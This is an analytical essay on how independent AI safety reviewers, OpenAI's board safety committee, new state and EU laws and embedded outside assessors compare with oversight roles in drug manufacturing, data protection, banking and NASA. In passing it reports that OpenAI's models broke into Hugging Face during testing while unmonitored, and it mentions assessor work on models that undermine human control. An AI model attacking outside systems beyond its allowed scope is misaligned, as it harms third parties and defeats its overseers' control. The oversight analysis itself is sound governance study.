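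A reviewer with a safe job and a generous budget can still approve a dangerous product because she saw only a summary. The dispute over Google's Bard was about whether a director had softened two reviewers' warning before it reached senior leaders. Reviewers can avoid these problems if they are allowed to run their own tests, read the raw results and write directly to the board.

But even full access does not help a team assess something the company never measured. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

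An independent reviewer who asked OpenAI's managers for everything they knew in early July might have learned little, even if they answered honestly. She would also have needed the authority to require monitoring before the tests began. Responsible-AI teams often ask to see the company's evidence, but the right to decide what evidence it collects may be more useful.

### Does competition wear independence down?

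*Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, by Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School, offers a general explanation for why teams lose influence. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to describe companies whose ethical oversight has little effect on their decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image. Leaders can sincerely want ethical review and still suppress it by shortening deadlines, leaving reviewers without the power to escalate, or dividing responsibility among too many departments.

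Frimpong's study used public documents and press reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He sorted the evidence by hand under five headings: each company's ethics structures, their authority, the competitive pressure, the means of escalation, and the outcome. He judged the ethics structures at all four companies to be more visible than influential, although none had openly rejected ethics.

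Frimpong acknowledges that he relied on public secondary sources, did no interviews and coded the documents alone. He also picked only companies with documented controversies or disputes. A company whose reviewers quietly won their arguments would have been less likely to qualify, so finding the pattern in all four cases is weak evidence of how common the problem is. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as an example of the risk, so it is hard to see what evidence from a large AI company would have counted against the theory.

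The journal accepted the paper on July 21, 2026, before OpenAI's expensive pauses in August and September. The pauses are consistent with the paper, since Frimpong acknowledges that public scrutiny can restore a team's influence, but they suggest that competition is not always the strongest pressure on a company. The paper is more useful as a list of ways a team can lose power than as evidence that teams usually lose it.

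### OpenAI's board committee

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are in a stronger position than any employee. They can halt a release, and the chief executive cannot simply fire them because they are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. But they have limited time and staff, and they have ties to the corporation they oversee.

The committee's members all serve part-time. If five members each gave it one day a week, their combined hours would equal those of one full-time employee, while the company they oversee trains and tests models around the clock. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping with this oversight, although it had hired people to give out grants. The restructuring agreements require the corporation to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources for free, so the company provides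 the help for its own oversight, on terms that are not public.

Nobody has publicly named an employee who works for the committee, though it may have help that outsiders don't know about. Not For Private Gain also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The lawyer had asked about staff for safety research, so Taylor may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's oversight.

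Until early September 2026, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. The others were overseeing decisions they were also responsible for. Directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so in theory this overlap shouldn't affect safety. But they first have to agree on what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not published its definition. A director who has just approved the year's revenue plan on the corporation's board may find it harder to see a delay as purely a matter of safety on the nonprofit's.

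David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI features both on its website. Not For Private Gain says this may create conflicts of interest. Overlap lets directors hear about the corporation's plans early, but the committee doesn't need complete overlap for that, because Kolter can attend the corporation's board meetings without being a member.

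The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano joined on September 9, and the campaign site that tracks OpenAI's promises counts him as that director. The committee had four members when O'Brien wrote about it in 2025. If those four remain, two of the five members are now outside the corporation's board, one short of a majority.

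Christiano adds expertise as well as a vote. He helped develop a central method for training language models while he worked at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it wanted an agreeable overseer.

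His statement does not mention staff, new powers or better access to information. Another part-time expert can ask better questions at meetings but cannot monitor the company between them. Christiano wants outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can verify little of the committee's own work. Kolter had not publicly commented on the summer's security incidents when Christiano joined, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

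### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These are the people most likely to be on a responsible-AI team. A company may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

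An employee who sues must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without her report. This rule helps the employee when the company cites a confidentiality policy, because it puts much of the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records.

The law protects an employee only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A reviewer worried about fraud with cloned voices would rarely qualify. Outside evaluators are not among the people she may report to, so a conversation with METR would not clearly be protected. The law lets her expose an override, but it does not let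 her or the attorney general block the release.

The framework California can enforce against OpenAI is the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out a provision in the older *Preparedness Framework* that makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If that reading is right, the enforceable framework gives OpenAI's internal reviewers a smaller role than the older one does.

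Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a review or recorded an objection only after launch, and managers who expect an audit have more reason to keep honest records. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and it exposes a decision to override the team's objection without preventing it. Auditors who want next year's contract may also be reluctant to embarrass the client.

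The European code of practice comes closest to setting conditions for independence. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies assign separate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the whole process works. The senior executive in charge of monitoring must not also be responsible for activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. Companies also agree to provide enough people, money, information and computing power, to give risk staff sufficient independence, and not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. METR's (2025) template for companies following the code includes sections on risk responsibility and independent external assessors.

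These duties match most of what a team needs, but the code is voluntary and does not give the team a veto, because the company judges whether the risk is acceptable. The code helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine those that refuse. Of these laws, only the AI Act gives an outsider a way to stop a release, and a regulator would most likely use it once the model was on the market.

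### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors do not depend on the company for promotion, but they know less than its staff. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It wants assessors to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

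Until recently, a company could also control what outsiders published. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its report on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. After the Hugging Face break-in, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where noted, so readers could see where the company had limited the evidence.

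Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began pilot assessments under agreements announced in November. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

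Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the rules. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behaviour. They accept no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but the staff can publish what they asked for and what the company refused.

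A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can go to the committee directly. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the public report, but the committee receives the unredacted version. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

Employees have less freedom to approach the assessors. NPR reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI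 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Employees with doubts about a model may not find this arrangement very reassuring a month after the firings.

The assessors also depend on the company. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and the details are not settled, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without payment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, also asks for time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it can also mean the public hears of an objection only after the company has decided what to do about it.

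None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. An assessor who finds a serious fault in an unreleased OpenAI model cannot warn the public, at least under Transluce's agreement. She can send her findings to the SSC, which can halt the model. Her report would give the committee evidence that OpenAI's executives had not edited, which it otherwise seems to lack. But the committee is part-time and has no known staff, and it would have to read, understand and act on the report before the launch.

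## What safety and quality functions in other industries show

Since the 1970s, American law has required drug companies to let their quality-control staff block the release of a product. European data protection officers have strong job protection but can only advise. Chief risk officers' power varies from bank to bank, and NASA gave some of its engineers authority over safety requirements after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. These roles have existed long enough to show how a veto, a secure job and outside enforcement work in practice.

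### Drug factories and the power to reject a batch

In an American drug factory, a quality control unit decides whether each batch can go on sale. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's strength or purity, including the tests a batch has to pass, and it must have adequate laboratories available. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, it must also review and approve the production records.

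Suppose a batch of tablets contains 15% too much of a drug. If the factory's quality unit rejects the batch, neither the factory manager nor the chief executive can legally sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can go to court to have the tablets seized or to stop production. The rule protects the unit's decision, but the company still chooses who runs the unit, what she earns and whether she keeps her job.

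The European Union (EU) makes one named person answerable instead. Its directive on human medicines (EU, 2001) requires a "qualified person" to certify in a register that each batch meets the rules, and the register must be available to inspectors for at least five years. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which explains how the duty works, a batch must stay at the factory or in quarantine elsewhere until the qualified person certifies it. The company needs safeguards, such as separate storage or software controls, to stop anyone from shipping the batch early.

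A qualified person needs a relevant degree and practical experience, so a manager who dislikes her answer can't ask just any colleague to sign. The EU also lets national authorities suspend a qualified person who faces proceedings for neglecting her duties. She would risk her career if she gave in to a manager's pressure to certify a bad batch, so she has a selfish reason to refuse as well as a professional one.

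She can't check everything herself, though. The European Commission lists 21 matters that she may delegate, from supplier audits to staff training, and accepts that she will rely on the company's own quality system. She may also certify a batch after something unexpected happens during manufacture, provided the drug meets its specifications and an assessment finds that the effect on quality and safety is negligible.

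The European QP Association asked its members, who can block a medicine's release, whether they would certify a medicine after regulators had found that a site in its supply chain broke manufacturing rules. Of the 413 who replied, 44% said they would do so to avoid a shortage. A patient without medicine may be worse off than one whose medicine came from a factory with poor records. Only about a quarter of the members answered, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that people with a veto don't think only of the harm they might be blamed for.

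### How well companies use the drug veto

A legal veto doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it well. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections in the year to September 2025. Inspectors found nothing that needed action in 22% of them, problems that companies could fix voluntarily in 60%, and problems serious enough for official action in the remaining 18%, or about 236 inspections.

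Those figures include every kind of manufacturing fault, but others concern the quality units specifically. *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the most common violation in the 2024 fiscal year was a quality unit's failure to have or follow written procedures, which inspectors cited 184 times. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) reports that 62 of the 135 warning letters sent after inspections the following year cited the rule on quality units. Excluding the 16 letters about clinical trials, the share among manufacturers was about 52%.

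These figures show that when a drug company is in serious trouble, the people with the power to stop production have often not done their job. They don't show that half of all quality units fail, because the FDA chooses which factories to inspect partly by risk and sends warning letters only to some of the companies it inspects. Its citation counts are also incomplete because they leave out reports that inspectors prepare by hand, according to the FDA's *Inspection Observations* page. A missing procedure may never have harmed a patient, and the figures don't count the bad batches that quality units caught or distinguish careless units from those that were afraid of the factory manager.

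The FDA can hold up a drug application over failures by a factory's quality unit, so an executive who wants to sell a new drug has a commercial reason to want a quality unit that works. Of nearly 10,000 applications that required the FDA to assess a factory, it held up about 12% because of problems at the factory. Failures by quality units were among the problems it commonly cited.

Stopping a drug after it has gone on sale is harder. Hartmann and Oestreich note that the FDA relies on companies to recall drugs voluntarily. On March 26, 2025, the agency recommended that the manufacturer Kenil Healthcare recall all its unexpired drugs on the American market. The company agreed two weeks later and began the recall after 29 days, on April 24. If a quality unit had rejected the drugs at the factory, it would have avoided this delay.

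### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 gives this officer unusually strong protection. Her employer must involve her early in anything that concerns personal data, give her the resources she needs and let her report directly to top management. Nobody may tell her how to do the job, and her employer may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it.

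Article 39 of the GDPR lists a data protection officer's tasks, which include advising her employer, monitoring whether it follows the law and cooperating with the regulator. She cannot forbid anything. If she advises a hospital not to share patients' records and its managers share them anyway, ignoring her advice is not an offence, but sharing the records may be one, and the regulator can stop it or fine the hospital.

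EU law treats some decision-making power as a conflict of interest. In the 2023 X-Fab Dresden case, the Court of Justice ruled that a data protection officer cannot also hold a post in which she decides why and how her employer uses personal data, because she would be checking her own decisions. Schuett gives a similar reason for keeping reviewers out of the first of the three lines. Drug regulators evidently disagree, since an American quality unit both approves procedures and checks whether people followed them. This may be because the quality unit does not decide what to make or why.

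The best evidence on whether employers listen to data protection officers comes from *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Twenty-five of these regulators examined the officers' position during 2023, and most used a shared questionnaire that drew 17,490 replies. Announcing the results, the EDPB reported that most officers were consulted in most cases and that employers followed their opinions "quite well", but that this was still not true for too many officers.

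That is more encouraging than the interviews with AI ethics staff, but the evidence is weaker than the number of replies suggests. Organisations sent 86% of the replies, and the EDPB acknowledges that an organisation may describe its own compliance more favourably than its officer would. Answers were also more positive where regulators were formally investigating a few organisations than where they sent a mass anonymous survey. The results don't show whether employers act on advice that would be expensive to follow.

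Many officers also lack time and money. In countries where regulators questioned only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents thought the officer had enough resources, compared with 66% where they questioned only public bodies. Public-sector officers were less likely to have a deputy (36% against 56%) or a budget (27% against 57%). Even if her employer cannot fire her, an officer with one day a week for the job may miss most of what the organisation does.

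Article 38 leaves executives free to reject advice, so AI companies could adopt most of it without giving up any decisions. It would help a reviewer who fears losing her job for objecting to a launch. It would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, because a company can still dismiss a data protection officer for other reasons. The EDPB recommends that officers be able to collect evidence of interference with their independence, which would at least help a court decide whose account to believe.

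### Chief risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer monitors risks across the whole bank, from bad loans to losing trades. Some banks give this officer a veto over individual deals, but banking rules generally do not. The rules deal mainly with the officer's access to directors and job security. Federal Reserve rules adopted in 2014 require the largest American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a committee of the board. Under EU law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management.

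Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether a powerful risk function makes a bank safer. They studied 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they gave each company a score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
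- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The researchers combined the six facts using principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives the weights from patterns in the data, so they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

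The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on those days. Banks whose risk functions scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better returns for shareholders. From 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk functions in one year had lower tail risk in the next, once the researchers allowed for differences such as size.

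A cautious bank may be more likely both to hire a powerful risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not improve their risk functions the most afterwards, as would be expected if banks strengthened them in response to danger. Their risk functions were still weaker in the following decade. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed, which could explain both the weak risk function and the losses.

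The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time and by using two other statistical techniques. They concluded that changes in risk appetite could not explain the whole result, but they think such changes matter and are very hard to separate from the effect of the risk function. The simple correlation between the scores and tail risk was not statistically significant. The link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between banks, so it depends on whether they chose the right adjustments.

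Just having a risk officer was not enough. In 1994, 40% of the banks had one. By 2008 all of them did, and much of the industry needed rescuing that year. Lehman Brothers had a well-regarded chief risk officer and detailed risk limits. In 2007 it exceeded those limits, raised them and moved her to another job, and in 2008 it went bankrupt.

Risk officers may have made matters worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that large American banks increased their holdings of new and complicated derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. It suggests that the new officers favoured taking more risk for shareholders' benefit, and that other managers policed themselves less once someone else had the job. Critics of a responsible-AI veto similarly argue that it would lead product groups to stop checking their own work.

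In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found that banks with strong risk functions were less active in trading derivatives before the crisis and held fewer risky mortgage securities. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing the risk officer had, while the other study measured what happened after banks created the post. Similarly, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officers reported to the chief executive. An AI company that appoints a risk officer with a modest salary and no access to directors may therefore become more complacent without being better protected.

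### What investigators found after Columbia

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. As the shuttle returned on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and it broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

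The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had good pictures, and managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem because the shuttles had always returned. They were also under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. NASA had given some of them a screen saver that counted down to that date.

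NASA had safety staff, but the shuttle programme paid for much of their work and could decide how much of it to buy. The safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but contributed little. Engineers who worried about the wing had to prove it was unsafe, although NASA's rules were supposed to make managers prove it was safe. The engineers needed pictures of the wing to do that, but had to show there was a problem before they could get any.

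The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. This authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as warning signs and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Programme managers would keep control of everything else. Under the same arrangement, the vice president in the voice cloner case could choose the launch date and the price, but could not ship a product with a 4% failure rate when the limit was 1% unless the authority granted an exception.

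One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It separates the managers who build submarines from the engineers who set the technical rules and the staff who check compliance. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better engineering may explain much of the improvement. The programme also covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and resurface if water gets in, not whether the submarine should be built.

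### What NASA did with the advice

NASA first made its chief engineer the independent technical authority and gave senior engineers responsibility for particular systems. Within about two years it replaced this with an arrangement that ran through its research and flight centres, but it kept the principle that programmes should not control the money or careers of those who hold technical authority. An engineer who loses an argument with a programme manager can appeal as far as NASA's administrator, the head of the agency.

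The first serious test came in 2006. Discovery had lost a large piece of foam on the first flight after the accident, and NASA had grounded the shuttles again for nearly a year. At the review before the next flight, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned another part of the foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal. They explained that they feared more for the shuttle than for the crew, who could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

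The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier landings hadn't proved that foam was harmless. But unlike in 2003, the engineers' objection reached the decision-maker in their own words, and he had to explain in public why he was rejecting it. Some people want AI companies to adopt this kind of signed override. The objection was not a veto, because the authority behind it was independent of the shuttle programme but not of Griffin, who ran NASA.

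NASA's leaders were more cautious in 2024. After thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule, the agency brought it back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing maintained that it was safe. The capsule landed without serious trouble. NASA's leaders mentioned the lessons of Challenger and Columbia when they announced the decision. But the astronauts could also wait for another company's spacecraft, which made caution much easier than it would have been during Columbia's last flight in 2003.

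The table compares the formal arrangements in the four industries.

| Function | Power | Protection | Evidence on results | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug quality unit | Rejects any batch | Federal law and inspections | Faults in 62 of 135 warning letters | Poor use of the veto |
| EU qualified person | Certifies each batch before sale | Law, qualifications and a personal duty | Little beyond a survey of members | Reliance on the company's own system |
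| Data protection officer | Advises and monitors | No instructions, and no dismissal for doing the job | Mostly favourable survey replies | Too little time and money |
| Chief risk officer | Varies by bank | Access to directors, and sometimes their approval for removal | Lower losses at banks with strong functions, but an uncertain cause | A title without influence |
| NASA technical authority | Sets requirements and grants exceptions | Money and careers outside the programme | One public override and few cases | Dependence on the head of the agency |

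### What AI companies have in common with these industries

Commercial pressure is the clearest similarity. The factory manager had a hospital waiting, the banker had a bonus at stake and the shuttle manager had a countdown running, so each had reason to hope that a problem was minor. AI executives face the same pressure, and a rival's launch may increase it. In each industry, reviewers also get much of their information from the people they review.

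Another problem AI companies share with banks and NASA is that the worst harms are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Before Columbia's last mission, shuttles had flown 112 times without foam destroying one. If every flight carried the same risk, that record was consistent with a risk as high as 2.6% per flight. A company that has released 30 models without a catastrophe has even less reason for confidence, because its record is consistent with a risk of nearly 10% per release. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so the record of earlier models may be a poor guide to the new one's risk.

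The burden of proof therefore matters more for these harms than for common ones. Testers who have to show that a model will cause a catastrophe will nearly always fail, as the engineers without pictures did. But executives may also be unable to show that it won't, in which case requiring them to do so would keep anything dangerous from ever shipping. NASA dealt with this by setting technical requirements in advance and checking whether each flight met them. Frontier safety frameworks try to do the same, though most let executives decide whether the results are good enough.

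### What AI companies lack

A drug quality unit can usually test a batch against an agreed standard. For example, the accepted limit for diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent that has killed children who took contaminated cough syrup, is 0.10%. If a sample contains 0.3%, the unit can reject the batch without arguing about how much is acceptable. OpenAI had no comparable standard when it decided whether Astra's safeguards were adequate for a model with "Critical" hacking ability.

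The drug comparison also has a deeper weakness, which is that a quality unit only checks that each batch matches what the FDA approved. The FDA has already decided, usually after large clinical trials, whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its side effects. Releasing a new AI model combines both decisions. Someone has to judge whether the world is better off with the model, and someone has to check that the finished version has the safeguards the company promised. The quality unit is a good precedent for letting reviewers veto a release that lacks those safeguards. But the FDA makes the broader judgment about benefits and harms, so neither a drug company's executives nor its reviewers have the final say on it.

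Refusing a batch is also routine. A factory that makes 500 batches a year loses 0.2% of its output if the quality unit rejects one, and its staff get plenty of practice at rejecting them. A developer that releases three major models a year would lose a third of its releases if its reviewers blocked one. Reviewers at an AI company may therefore have to make their first refusal on a major launch, where refusing is hardest. Small products and updates are much more like batches, since a company ships hundreds of them and can hold one back with little disruption.

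AI reviewers do not belong to a licensed profession, so nobody can strike them off for approving a dangerous model, and an executive who wants a different opinion can appoint someone else. A licence is not essential, since American quality units work without one and chief risk officers don't need one. It would also be hard to license AI reviewers before the field agrees on what a competent reviewer should know. Even in the much more settled field of data protection, only about three-quarters of respondents to the EDPB said their organisation required expert knowledge of the rules, although the law requires it.

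The most important thing responsible-AI teams lack is probably a regulator that enforces their decisions. The FDA made 1,248 quality inspections in fiscal year 2025, about one for every five factories on its list. FDA investigator Simone Pitts told a conference that inspectors would be "camping out" to watch companies work, because people behave well at first and then return to their usual routine (Eglovitch). No government inspectors watch AI companies this way, and the laws in California and Illinois do not require developers to have reviewers who can refuse a release.

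A legislature could easily give responsible-AI teams a legal veto by copying the American rule on quality units, which is only four short paragraphs long. But the teams would also need clear standards to test against, and there would have to be inspectors who could tell when they had stopped testing. The FDA has both the standards and the inspectors, yet problems with quality units are still the fault it finds most often.

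Other arrangements depend less on outsiders. A company can keep a model off its public servers until a named person certifies it, just as European drug companies quarantine batches until they are certified. It can also let its reviewers set the safety limits and rule on exceptions while product managers decide everything else, as the Columbia accident investigators proposed for NASA. The chief executive could still override these controls, but she would have to do so openly, as NASA administrator Michael Griffin did in 2006.
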